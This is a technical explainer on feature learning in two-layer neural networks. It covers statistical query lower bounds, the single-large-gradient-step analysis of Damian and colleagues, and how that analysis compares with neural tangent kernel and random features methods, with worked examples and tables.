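A statistical query algorithm chooses a function q(x, y) and receives its expected value, with an error of at most some tolerance τ, instead of individual examples. In a correlational statistical query, q must have the form y h(x), the label times a function of the input. Each entry of the gradient of the squared loss is an average of 2(f(x) − y) times the derivative of f with respect to a weight. The part with f(x) contains no labels, so an algorithm that knows the input distribution can compute it without any data. The rest is a correlational query. For a first-layer weight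 at initialization, h(x) is −2a_j σ′(w_j·x) times one coordinate of x.

The lower bound uses the targets H_p(u·x)/√(p!) from the previous section, where the learner knows p but not u. The targets for two unit vectors u and v have correlation (u·v)^p, which is 0.0001 when u·v = 0.1 and p = 4. For any M, there are M unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all below roughly √(log M/d), so the correlations between their targets stay below ε = (log M/d)^(p/2).

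The rest of the proof is a counting lemma adapted from work by Szörényi. Suppose the answer to each query is zero whenever the tolerance allows it. An answer of zero rules out only the targets whose correlation with h exceeds τ. Because the targets are nearly uncorrelated, no h with a mean square of one can have a correlation above τ with many of them. Each query therefore rules out at most 2/(τ² − ε) targets, so finding the right one takes at least M(τ² − ε)/2 queries.

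M can be far larger than the number of queries q, because ε depends only on its logarithm. An algorithm with q queries can then succeed only if

τ² ≤ (log(qd)/d)^(p/2).

Damian and colleagues convert this into a number of examples by noting that an average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n. With τ = 1/√n, n must be at least about d^(p/2) unless the number of queries is exponentially large. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound to every single-index target, with the information exponent in place of p. By this measure, a target such as H₃ + H₁₀ is as hard as H₃, because the cubic term dominates the correlation between two versions of the target.

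Damian and colleagues acknowledge that the final conversion from tolerance to number of examples is a heuristic. The proof allows the error in each answer to be the worst possible within the tolerance, while real sampling errors are random. An algorithm might therefore learn more from n random examples than from worst-case answers with tolerance 1/√n, so the theorem does not strictly prove that gradient descent needs d^(p/2) examples.

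The logarithm also makes a large difference in moderate dimensions. With d = 100, p = 4 and a thousand queries, log(qd) is about 11.5, and the formula taken at face value gives only about 75 examples, compared with 10,000 without the logarithm. The bound shows how the required number of examples grows with d, but it rules out very little for a problem of this size.

Finally, the correlational bound applies only to algorithms that use the label as a multiplier. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) points out that other algorithms can do much better, for instance by using a different loss or reusing examples. Ordinary training passes over the same data many times, so the bound is not a limit on neural networks in general.

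### How far one step is from the best possible

One gradient step uses correlational queries, so the lower bound applies to it, but the step needs far more data than the bound requires. The table compares the two amounts for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The first column of counts uses the form of the bound in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024). This form never drops below d.

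| Information exponent | Correlational lower bound | One step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

For exponent 1 there is no gap. Bruna and Hsu show that the squared error of the linear estimator β, relative to its squared length, is about d/n, so n only needs to be a moderate multiple of d. No method can improve on this rate.

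The gap begins at exponent 2, the case for which Damian and colleagues designed Algorithm 1. They acknowledge in their discussion that their lower bound rules out only n ≤ d for quadratic signals, and that other methods learn such targets with about d examples. For a single step, the negative theorem of Dandi and colleagues shows that about d² examples are needed, so the count is not an artifact of the proof. That would have been a reasonable suspicion, because *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) observes that analyses of gradient descent on a full dataset often give higher example counts than analyses that use each example once.

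Training the first layer for longer closes much of the gap. The smoothed version of stochastic gradient descent studied by Damian, Nichani and colleagues matches the correlational bound up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of polynomial targets with close to d examples. They call the d² rate sub-optimal, and their analysis indicates that improving on it requires the number of first-layer steps to grow with d.

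In principle, about d examples are enough to locate u for any single-index target, whatever its information exponent. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove this with a brute-force search that checks a dense set of candidate directions against the data. In 100 dimensions, a set with spacing 0.1 has on the order of 10^100 members, so nobody could run the search. For polynomial targets, some fast algorithms that transform the labels before looking for correlations also need only about d examples. So for polynomials, the higher powers of d in the table come from the restricted way a gradient step uses the labels, not from a shortage of information in the data.

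Dandi and colleagues argue in favour of the single large step because its gradient is an average of independent terms, so many machines can compute it at once, in time of order d + log n. Stochastic gradient descent has to process its examples in sequence, which takes time of at least order d^(ℓ/2+1), even in the smoothed version. For ℓ = 4 and d = 100, that is about a million sequential operations, compared with just over a hundred for the single step. But the single step would need 100 million examples and enough machines to process them in parallel, so the advantage matters only when data and hardware are plentiful and time is short.

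## Why redraw the biases and retrain the output weights?

With enough examples, one step turns most of the first-layer weight vectors close to the line through u. The network's output then depends on x almost entirely through the single number z = u·x, and the remaining task is to fit the curve g to noisy points (z, y). *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work in the same way. The first stage recovers only the direction, and the second uses random biases and new output weights to approximate g. Fitting a curve in one variable is easy, but the network can't do it straight after the step because its biases are still zero.

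### Where the kinks fall

Suppose the step has worked perfectly, so that w_j = s_j u for some positive or negative number s_j. With zero bias, neuron j outputs max(0, s_j z), which is zero on one side of z = 0 and a straight line on the other. Any weighted sum of such functions has the form

A max(0, z) + B max(0, −z).

However many neurons there are, the head can adjust only the two numbers A and B, and the function's only kink is at z = 0. The best fit to the target z² − 1 is 0.80|z|, which explains 32% of the variance.

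The bias b_j sets where the output max(0, s_j z + b_j) bends, which is at z = −b_j/s_j. The output weight a_j determines how much the slope of the whole sum changes there. Different biases put the bends in different places, so the network can approximate a curve with connected straight segments.

The quadratic-plus-quartic target from the experiment of Damian and colleagues shows how this works. Written out in powers of z, it is

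g(z) = H₂(z)/2 + H₄(z)/(4√3) ≈ 0.144z⁴ − 0.366z² − 0.067.

The curve looks like a W, with a low peak at zero and steep arms that reach 8.3 at z = ±3. Its second derivative is 1.73z² − 0.73, which is negative for |z| < 0.65 and positive elsewhere. Neurons that bend near the middle therefore need negative output weights, and those further out need positive ones. A broken line with 23 bends, spaced 0.25 apart, stays within 0.12 of the curve for z between −3 and 3.

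The general rule is a version of Taylor's formula. For any smooth function q on the interval from −1 to 1,

q(z) = q(1) + q′(1)(z − 1) + ∫ q″(t) max(0, t − z) dt,

where t runs from −1 to 1. The function max(0, t − z) is a ReLU neuron with input weight −1 and bias t, so the formula gives its output weight: the second derivative of q at t. For q(z) = z⁴ it becomes

z⁴ = 4z − 3 + ∫ 12t² max(0, t − z) dt.

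Damian and colleagues use this identity to build every power of z from ReLU neurons with random biases. They get the constant and linear terms from the same neurons, which requires input weights of both signs. The twin neurons have these because the gradient step moves them in opposite directions. Damian and colleagues start their lemma with uniform biases between −1 and 1, then cover biases from N(0, 1) by giving zero weight to neurons with |b| > 1 and reweighting the rest.

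Random biases help only with some activations. If σ(t) = t², then (sz + b)² is a quadratic in z for every s and b, so no choice of output weights can produce a quartic. Zhang and colleagues, who draw their biases uniformly from −3 to 3, explicitly assume that averages of σ(±z + b) over random signs and biases, with bounded weights, can approximate every power of z. ReLU satisfies this assumption, and they prove that a function that is quadratic near zero and linear further out does too.

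With several hidden directions, each neuron computes a function of one projection v_j·x, where v_j lies in the hidden subspace. Powers of different projections combine into polynomials of several variables. For example,

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4.

This only works if the vectors v_j spread out over the subspace. If they all lie close to the line through u₁ + u₂, the head needs very large output weights to extract (x₁ − x₂)² from small differences between nearly identical neurons. The condition number κ measures this difficulty, so it appears in the resource requirements of both stages.

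The biases are zero during the first step mainly for convenience, because every neuron then has the same Hermite coefficients. Cornacchia and Massoulié note that further technical work could handle random biases from the start. The loss is not convex in the biases, so redrawing them instead of training them keeps the second stage convex.

### Why the step size is of order √d

The new biases have a typical size of one, while the useful part of the gradient has a length of order 1/√d. If the weights had that length, the bias would dominate the input to most neurons. Those neurons would be active on nearly all examples, and so act as linear functions, or on almost none, and so act as zero. Multiplying the gradient by a step size of order √d makes the weights similar in scale to the biases.

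The table shows the effect in 100 dimensions for the target (u·x)² − 1, scaled to variance one. It assumes unlimited data, so the gradient has no sampling error.

| Step size | Typical size of s_j | Half of the kinks lie between | Share of kinks between −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | −8.9 and 8.9 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.1 | −0.89 and 0.89 | 82% |
| 100 | 11 | −0.09 and 0.09 | 98% |

With a step size of 1, most kinks fall where there are almost no examples. With a step size of 100, half of them are close to zero, which is almost the same as having no biases. With a step size of 10, which is √d, the kinks are spread over the range of the data.

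Only the ratio of weights to biases affects where the kinks fall. A step size of 1 with biases a tenth as large would put the kinks in the same places as a step size of 10. But each neuron's output would be a tenth as large, so the output weights would have to be ten times larger to produce the same function, and ridge regression penalises large output weights.

The proof includes the same trade-off. Damian and colleagues set the step size below √d by a logarithmic factor, so that with high probability w_j·x_i stays between −1 and 1, the interval on which their identity for powers holds. Building a polynomial of degree k directly from the small gradients would require output weights whose mean square grows like (rdκ²)^k. Multiplying the gradients by η divides this mean square by η^(2k), or about d^k, so the dimension cancels and r^k κ^(2k) remains. With a step size of order one, the dimension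 would not cancel, and the same argument would require at least d^p examples for a target of degree p, as many as for learning an arbitrary polynomial.

### From a good head to a low test error

So far, the argument shows that suitable output weights exist when there are infinitely many neurons. Damian and colleagues then have to show that m neurons are enough, that training finds suitable weights, and that the trained network works on new examples.

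For the first part, they replace the average over all possible neurons with an average over the m neurons in the network. This gives a head a* whose mean squared error on the training inputs, measured against the noiseless target, is at most about

1/n + r^p κ^(2p)/m,

and whose squared length ‖a*‖² is at most about r^p κ^(2p)/m. The neurons don't have to lie exactly in the hidden subspace. Each one also contains sampling error in other directions, and the construction chooses output weights for which these errors cancel in the average over neurons.

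Nobody could compute a* in practice, because its formula uses the unknown target, but ridge regression can find a head whose training loss is at least as low. The heads whose norm is at most that of a* include a* itself, so the best of them on the training data has a training loss no higher than that of a*. Because the problem is convex, this best head also solves a ridge regression with some penalty λ, and gradient descent with weight decay λ can approximate it to any accuracy. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists but doesn't give a way to choose it. In their experiments, Damian and colleagues tuned λ on a separate set of 100,000 examples, which their reported sample sizes don't include.

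A low training loss could still be the result of overfitting. To rule this out, they use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs ε_i = ±1 on the training inputs. If even the best function in the class matches them poorly, training and test errors must be close. For fixed features φ(x) and heads of length at most B, the best match is

(B/n) ‖Σ ε_i φ(x_i)‖ ≈ B√(m/n),

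because there are m features, each of ordinary size. Inserting B² = r^p κ^(2p)/m gives √(r^p κ^(2p)/n). The width m cancels, so adding neurons does not make this bound worse.

The calculation assumes that the features do not depend on the examples in the sum, but they do when Algorithm 1 reuses its data. Damian and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for every first layer whose weight vectors have length at most one, including vectors that happen to line up with the random signs. The average of ε_i x_i has length about √(d/n), whereas its component along a direction fixed in advance is about 1/√n. The bound is therefore larger by a factor of √d, so it requires d times as many examples.

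With fresh data for the second stage, the simpler calculation applies. The extra factor is probably an artefact of the proof, because the worst case would require weight vectors that fit the noise in individual examples, and each w_j is an average over at least d² examples. Another lemma in the same proof shows that the inputs w_j·x_i keep their ordinary size even on the examples used to compute w_j.

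### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of Damian and colleagues combines the two stages. The target is a polynomial of degree p in r hidden directions, with mean square one and an average Hessian of rank r. The label noise is +ς or −ς with equal probability. The theorem requires n to be at least about d²κ²r and d to be at least about κr^(3/2). Then, for a suitable λ and enough training steps for the head, with probability at least 0.99,

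E|f(x) − y| − ς ≤ √(d r^p κ^(2p)/n) + √(r^p κ^(2p)/m) + n^(−1/4),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The first term bounds overfitting, the second is the cost of having only m neurons, and the third comes from random variation in the label noise.

When κ is moderate, the right side is small once n is well above d²r + d r^p and m is well above r^p. Training the head on fresh data reduces the required number of samples to d²r + r^p. The table compares these terms for d = 100, leaving out constants, some of which depend on p.

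| Hidden directions r | Degree p | Finding the subspace, d²r | Fitting the head on the same data, d r^p | Fitting the head on fresh data, r^p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 20,000 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 50,000 | 62,500 | 625 |
| 5 | 6 | 50,000 | 1,562,500 | 15,625 |

For one or two directions, finding the subspace takes most of the data, and reusing the examples adds little to the amount needed. For five directions and degree six, the extra data needed because of reuse makes up most of the total. The remaining r^p is unavoidable, since learning an arbitrary polynomial of degree p in r variables takes about that many examples even when the subspace is known.

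The error measure on the left side is weak because it ignores deviations of up to ς from the true value. If the network's output is off by δ, averaging over the two possible noise values gives an absolute error equal to the larger of |δ| and ς. Subtracting ς leaves only the part of |δ| that exceeds ς. With ς = 1, a network that was wrong by 0.5 everywhere would have an excess error of zero. The experimental results are given as squared error, which counts small deviations too.

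### A new target on the same subspace

After the step, the first layer contains information about the hidden subspace but very little about the shape of g. The same first layer should therefore work for other functions of the same directions, with only a new head. Theorem 3 of Damian and colleagues confirms this. They pretrain the first layer on at least about d²κ²r examples of one target, then fit the head to N examples of a second polynomial that depends on the same subspace. The excess error is at most about

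√(r^p κ^(2p)/min(m, N)) + N^(−1/4).

N and m only need to be of order r^p, which does not depend on the dimension d. Retraining just the last layer is also a popular way to adapt a pretrained network.

The average Hessian of the second target can have any rank, including zero, so transfer can help even when Algorithm 1 would learn nothing from that target alone, as with H₃(u·x). If a related task has a quadratic part along u, the first layer can learn u from that task, and fitting H₃ becomes a problem in one variable. Pretraining then needs about d² examples, whereas learning H₃ from scratch with one gradient step would need d³ examples and a different activation.

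The two subspaces must match closely. Suppose pretraining has found u exactly, but the new target is H₃(v·x), where v is at an angle θ to u. The best prediction based on u·x explains a fraction cos⁶θ of the target's variance, which is 91% at 10 degrees but 12.5% at 45 degrees. Retraining the head cannot recover the rest.

In their preprint, Damian and colleagues write that d²r pretraining examples are "sufficient", but the version published at the COLT conference has "necessary". Theorem 3 proves only that they are sufficient. A later lower bound by Dandi and colleagues supports "necessary", but only for a single gradient step.

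Damian and colleagues tested transfer in d = 10 dimensions. They pretrained on n examples of the quadratic-plus-quartic target, then fitted the head to N examples of H₃(u·x)/√6, with label noise of variance one. With n = 1 or n = 10, the network did no better than predicting zero until N reached about d³, or 1,000, just as a method with fixed random features would. Once n reached d², or 100, the network needed only a few new examples to do better than predicting zero, and its error fell quickly as N increased.

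The theory predicts the change at n = d². But with d = 10, the thresholds d² and d³ are only a factor of ten apart. An experiment at a single value of d also can't show that the number of new examples stays constant as d grows, which is the theorem's main claim.

### Training both layers at once

Ordinary training updates both layers at every step and never redraws the biases, so a proof about separate stages may not apply to it. Each neuron's gradient is proportional to its output weight, so changes in the output weights speed up, slow down or reverse the first layer's movement. The errors that drive the gradient also change as the network's output grows.

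Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that training both layers together can work well on a version of the XOR problem, where the inputs are vectors of d random signs and the label is −x₁x₂. With standard stochastic gradient descent, a ReLU network learns this function from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. At first the network's output is so small that many neurons evolve independently, as they do in the one-step analysis. Some of them develop a large component in the right direction. Their output weights then grow, which makes their first-layer weights grow faster, so these neurons come to dominate the network even if they were a small minority.

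This feedback is missing when the output weights are fixed. Glasgow points out that if all output weights kept the same absolute value, the irrelevant components could grow about as fast as the useful ones, unless training kept the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ closely balanced. Glasgow also argues that layer-wise training may limit which functions a network can learn efficiently. The XOR result needs far fewer examples than the d² needed for a single step, but it doesn't show that joint training is the reason, since Zhang and colleagues also get close to d examples with layer-wise training.

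*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) covers an even simpler target, a linear function. It proves that gradient descent on both layers of a network with two ReLU neurons, reusing the same data at every step, learns this target from a constant multiple of d examples. Two such neurons can represent a linear function exactly, because max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, so the output weights have no unknown curve to fit.

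Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2025), in *Joint Learning in the Gaussian Single Index Model*, do treat an unknown curve, but they replace the network with a single direction w and a freely adjustable function h. Both change continuously to reduce the expected loss. If g_k and h_k are the normalised Hermite coefficients of the target and of h, and m now stands for the correlation w·u, the equations are

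dh_k/dt = g_k mᵏ − h_k,

dm/dt = (1 − m²) Σ_k k h_k g_k m^(k−1).

Suppose the target is H₃, scaled so that g₃ = 1, and m starts at −0.1. If h is fixed at the correct function, dm/dt is positive, so m rises to zero and stalls there. If h can change, h₃ becomes negative because it follows m³. This reverses the direction of m, and both m and h₃ go to −1. The prediction is then correct, since −H₃(−z) = H₃(z).

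Joint training avoids this problem, but it can be slow. While m is small, h₃ shrinks to about m³, so the signal that moves w almost disappears. Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer show that reaching a fixed correlation takes time of order d^(s−1) when the information exponent s is at least 2, or d² for H₃. With h fixed at the correct function and a favourable starting sign, the same equations give a time of order √d. This supports keeping the output weights at ±1 while the first layer moves, as Algorithm 1 does.

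*Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) studies joint training of both layers of an actual network, in the limit of infinite width and unlimited data. The output weights train 1/ε times as fast as the first layer. The network learns the constant part of g in time of order ε log(1/ε), and the linear part in time of order √ε log(1/ε). For ε = 0.0001, these times are about 0.0009 and 0.09, ignoring constant factors. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had predicted both times with a non-rigorous calculation.

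The quadratic part is harder to analyse because the network has to learn it without losing the parts it has already fitted. In simulations by Gerbelot and Mourrat, a small fraction of the neurons grew very large to fit the quadratic part, while the others shifted to preserve the constant and linear parts. They prove that this interaction cannot be ignored, but not how long the network takes to learn the quadratic part. Algorithm 1 avoids the issue by subtracting the constant and linear parts from the labels before training. Gerbelot and Mourrat describe joint learning of an unknown function by a two-layer network as "still unresolved".

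Most recent theory therefore still treats the layers separately. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) train only the first layer and keep the output weights and biases fixed, to "avoid inessential technicalities". *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves its guarantee for layer-wise training and leaves open whether training all parameters together is as efficient.

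Zhang and colleagues' algorithm has to stop training the first layer at the right time, because all the neurons collapse onto the strongest hidden direction if that layer trains for too long. They suspect that a network may find this stopping time by itself if both layers train together. In a small experiment, they trained a network with the Adam optimiser on the target x₁² + x₂²/2, up to scaling, and recorded the smallest exponent α for which d^α examples were enough. The exponent fell as d grew, which fits their prediction that it approaches one, although they searched only between 1.1 and 1.8. The network had four neurons with the activation t², so it could represent the target exactly, and the experiment did not test whether training can fit an unknown curve while it finds the hidden directions.

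## How does this differ from the neural tangent kernel view?

When the two-stage analysis appeared in 2022, the leading theory of gradient descent on wide networks was the neural tangent kernel (NTK) view, which assumes that the first-layer weights hardly change. Each neuron therefore computes almost the same function of x after training as it did at random initialization. Many tiny weight changes still add up to a large change in the output, so the network can fit its training data without learning features. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

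### Training as regression on fixed features

Suppose that training changes each w_j by a small vector δ_j and each a_j by a small number Δa_j. To first order, the output becomes

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σ_j Δa_j σ(w_j·x) + Σ_j a_j σ′(w_j·x)(δ_j·x),

where f₀ is the initial output, and w_j and a_j keep their initial values on the right-hand side. This expression is nonlinear in x but linear in the changes, so training amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features. Each neuron supplies its output σ(w_j·x) and the d entries of the vector a_jσ′(w_j·x)x. With 1,000 neurons in 100 dimensions, that makes 101,000 features. The neuron outputs alone give the random features model.

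Regression on these features depends on the inputs only through the inner products of their feature vectors, which define the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σ_j [σ(w_j·x)σ(w_j·x′) + a_j² σ′(w_j·x)σ′(w_j·x′)(x·x′)].

Suppose the neurons are ReLUs with zero bias and output weights of ±1. A randomly oriented neuron is active on both x and x′ with probability (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between them, so each neuron contributes (x·x′)(π − θ)/(2π) to the second part on average. This contribution depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them.

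If gradient descent takes very small steps, the prediction at any x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(2/n) Σ_i K(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i).

On the training set, this is a linear differential equation for the n errors. The part of the error along an eigenvector of the n × n kernel matrix with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−2λt/n). If every eigenvalue is positive, the training loss falls to zero exponentially fast, even though the original loss is not convex in the first-layer weights. This convergence result is the main success of the NTK view. Training first removes the parts of the error along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which suggests a reason for stopping early.

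*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the linear model explains why gradient descent selects one particular solution among the many that fit the data, and how that solution can fit noisy training labels perfectly and still predict well on new inputs.

### One gradient, two uses

The kernel view and the two-stage procedure start from the same first gradient. We can compare how they use it on the example target (u·x)² − 1, scaled to variance one, with d = 100, unlimited data and 10,000 ReLU neurons with output weights of ±1.

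For a small step size η, the linear expansion gives the change in the output. Averaged over random neurons, it is about

η × 0.45 × (m/d) × (u·x)² = 45η(u·x)²,

plus a constant. A step size of about 0.016 is therefore enough to produce the whole quadratic part of the target. Each weight vector moves by about 0.002, or 0.2% of its length, and the movement changes which side of a neuron an input falls on for fewer than one input in a thousand. The features are effectively frozen, and the gradient has served only to choose how to combine them.

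Algorithm 1 uses a step size of about 10, some 600 times larger, together with weight decay that removes the initial weights, so the linear expansion no longer applies. The step moves the features onto the right direction but makes the predictions much worse. Twin neurons now have weight vectors v and −v and output weights of opposite sign, and since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, each pair outputs a linear function of x. These outputs sum to a multiple of u·x, typically about 80 times u·x, which has no correlation with the target. The second stage corrects the output by redrawing the biases and refitting the head.

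### How the scale of the output decides

Ordinary training doesn't refit the head from scratch, so whether it learns features depends on how far the weights must move to fit the labels. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training "lazy" when the loss falls substantially while the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights hardly change. For the squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

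(distance of the initial output from the target) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

is much less than one. Multiplying the network's output by a factor α multiplies both kinds of derivative by α. If the initial output is zero, the ratio then falls in proportion to 1/α. A large enough α makes almost any smooth model lazy, whether or not it is wide.

A network with m neurons can be written as α Σ_j a_jσ(w_j·x), where the output weights a_j are random and equal to ±1. When the network is wide, the choice of α has to depend on m. If every w_j moves by a distance δ and all the effects add up, the output changes by about αmδ. An output change of order one therefore requires δ to be at least about 1/(αm). The table shows the two standard choices of α for 10,000 neurons.

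| Output scale α | Typical initial output | Minimum movement of each weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√m (NTK) | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 1/m (mean-field) | 0.007 | 1 |

With the NTK scaling, the distance the weights need to move tends to zero as the width grows, while with the mean-field scaling it stays comparable to the length of the weight vectors, so the features have to change. Chizat and colleagues bound their ratio for two-layer networks by a multiple of 1/√m + 1/(αm), which separates the two scalings in the same way.

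Ba and colleagues show the contrast in a simulation in 512 dimensions, with a target made of two ReLU neurons. They trained a network under each scaling until the training loss was below 0.001. The neurons moved towards the two target directions under mean-field scaling but stayed near their starting points under NTK scaling, so a low training loss does not show that a network has learned features.

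Algorithm 1 has α = 1, so by this criterion training the same network with small steps would be lazy. Algorithm 1 leaves the kernel regime only because its step is large. The network of Ba and colleagues has mean-field scaling, and they note that their larger step size matches the maximal-update parameterisation. This parameterisation, due to Yang and Hu, scales initial weights and learning rates with width so that the features in every layer keep changing. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives it from such scaling conditions and the requirement that the learning rate not need retuning as the network grows. For shallow networks, the parameterisation reduces to mean-field scaling.

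Infinite width therefore does not imply lazy training, although early work on the NTK could give that impression. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that the standard parameterisation is still the most common choice in practice. This parameterisation leads to the lazy regime at infinite width with small steps, but the finite networks that people train with it do learn features.

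### Why fixed features cannot favour u

The kernel above is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating both inputs together does not change K(x, x′). It therefore treats every possible hidden direction alike. We can use a counting argument to quantify this limitation.

After training on n examples, a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of n functions K(x_i, x), one per training input. The labels affect only the weights. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, which in high dimensions is close to the Gaussian case. Polynomials of degree k that are uncorrelated with all lower-degree polynomials form a space of about d^k/k! dimensions. The degree-k parts of the n functions span a subspace of at most n dimensions, whose orientation is random because the inputs have no preferred direction. On average, this subspace captures at most a fraction of about n/(d^k/k!) of any fixed target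 in the space. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses a similar bound on random subspaces in its lower bound for kernel methods.

| Degree | Dimensions of the space, d = 100 | Largest average share captured with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 5,049 | no limit |
| 3 | 171,600 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 0.23% |

The limit holds even for the best possible weights, so no choice of ridge penalty can avoid it. It also holds for a target that varies along only one direction, such as H₄(u·x), because none of the n functions depends on u.

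Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) prove the sharp version in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. If n is below d^(ℓ+1) by a polynomial factor, no rotation-invariant kernel method can do better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression reaches that limit once n is above d^ℓ by a similar factor. These methods therefore need about d^p examples to fit a polynomial of degree p. The result also covers the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth with the usual Gaussian initialization, so adding layers does not help while training stays lazy.

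Having too few neurons has a similar effect. Ghorbani and colleagues show that when the width is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), a random features model can fit only polynomials up to degree ℓ, and the first-layer part of the NTK model only those up to degree ℓ + 1, even with unlimited data. With 1,000 neurons in 100 dimensions, the random features model can fit only linear functions, and the first-layer part of the NTK model can fit nothing beyond quadratics.

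Like the kernel method, the two-stage procedure is symmetric under rotation, so symmetry alone does not explain the gap between them. If someone rotated all the inputs, the learned weight vectors would rotate with them. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) notes that gradient descent on a fully connected network has this property whenever the initial weights have no preferred direction, and proves that it is a handicap when the target depends on only a few input coordinates. The two methods differ in how they use the labels. The kernel's features are fixed before any labels are used, but after a large gradient step in the two-stage procedure, the neurons depend on the labels and can line up with u.

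One step's advantage over a kernel depends on the target, because the number of samples a kernel needs grows with the highest degree in the target, while the number needed to find u with one step grows with the lowest. The table gives the orders of magnitude for d = 100 and z = u·x. For z³, the step uses the labels unchanged.

| Target | Examples for a kernel to fit it | Examples for one step to find u |
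|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| H₂(z) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H₂(z) + H₄(z) | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| H₄(z) | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

For the example target z² − 1 (H₂), one gradient step does not lower the order of examples needed relative to a fixed kernel. It has an advantage when the target has an easy low-degree part that reveals the direction and a harder high-degree part that remains to be fitted. For longer training, *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives a bound of about d^(s/2+2) examples for a two-layer network trained by gradient flow, where s is the information exponent. For a degree-six target with s = 2, this is about d³ examples, compared with d⁶ for a fixed kernel.

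### The floor when n is proportional to d

When n, d and m grow at the same rate, random features learn only the linear part of the target. In Proposition 1, Ba and colleagues combine earlier results to show that the same is true of ridge regression on the first-layer NTK features and ridge regression with smooth kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs or the distance between them. The test error of all these methods is at least the variance of the target's nonlinear part.

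The target (u·x)³ equals H₃ + 3H₁. Its nonlinear part, H₃, has 6 of the 15 units of variance, so these methods leave at least 40% of the variance unexplained. Ba and colleagues prove that, for certain targets with a linear part, a sufficiently large first step can reduce the error below the variance of the nonlinear part.

*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) plots what the network learns along u for the target tanh(u·x), with 2,000 dimensions and 2,000 neurons. Without a first-layer step, the network learned a straight line. After one large step on 5,000 examples, the curve followed tanh closely, including the flattening at both ends. The step can reduce the error only slightly for this target, because a linear function already explains about 93% of the variance of tanh. The plot is therefore better evidence that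 the step changes what the network can express than that it has a large practical benefit.

### The comparison in ten dimensions

Damian and colleagues tested the kernel prediction on the earlier ten-dimensional target, H₂/2 + H₄/(4√3). They compared Algorithm 1 with a random features model and a linearised NTK model, at widths of 100 and 1,000, with 10 random seeds per run. The theory predicts that a kernel returns zero below d² = 100 examples, then learns only the quadratic half of the target until the number of examples reaches d⁴ = 10,000.

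Both fixed-feature models followed this pattern. Their excess risk, the squared error above the label noise, fell from 1 to about 0.5 and stalled there. Algorithm 1's excess risk fell to nearly zero at both widths without stalling near 0.5.

With d = 10, however, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of limited data and limited width. Sample sizes went up to d⁵ at width 100, but at width 1,000 they stopped at d⁴, where the kernel threshold begins. The fixed-feature models at width 100 may have plateaued partly because they had too few neurons. A general quartic polynomial in ten variables has 1,001 coefficients, whereas 100 neurons provide only 100 random features and about 1,000 first-layer NTK features. The experiment agrees with the theory, but the evidence for the d^p law comes from the proofs.

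### Where kernels do as well

If a target has no small hidden subspace, the first layer has little to find. When the subspace's dimension r is close to the input dimension d, Algorithm 1 needs r^p examples for its head, about as many as the d^p that the kernel needs.

Kernels can also benefit from structure in the inputs. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, study inputs that vary more within the hidden subspace than outside it. If the subspace has d₀ dimensions and the variance there is r² times as large, where r now stands for the ratio of standard deviations, the kernel behaves as if the dimension were

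d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

With d = 10,000, d₀ = 10 and a variance ratio of 100, the effective dimension is 100. A quadratic target then takes about 10,000 examples to learn instead of 100 million. The kernel's features are still fixed, but fewer examples are enough because the inputs already vary more along the useful directions.

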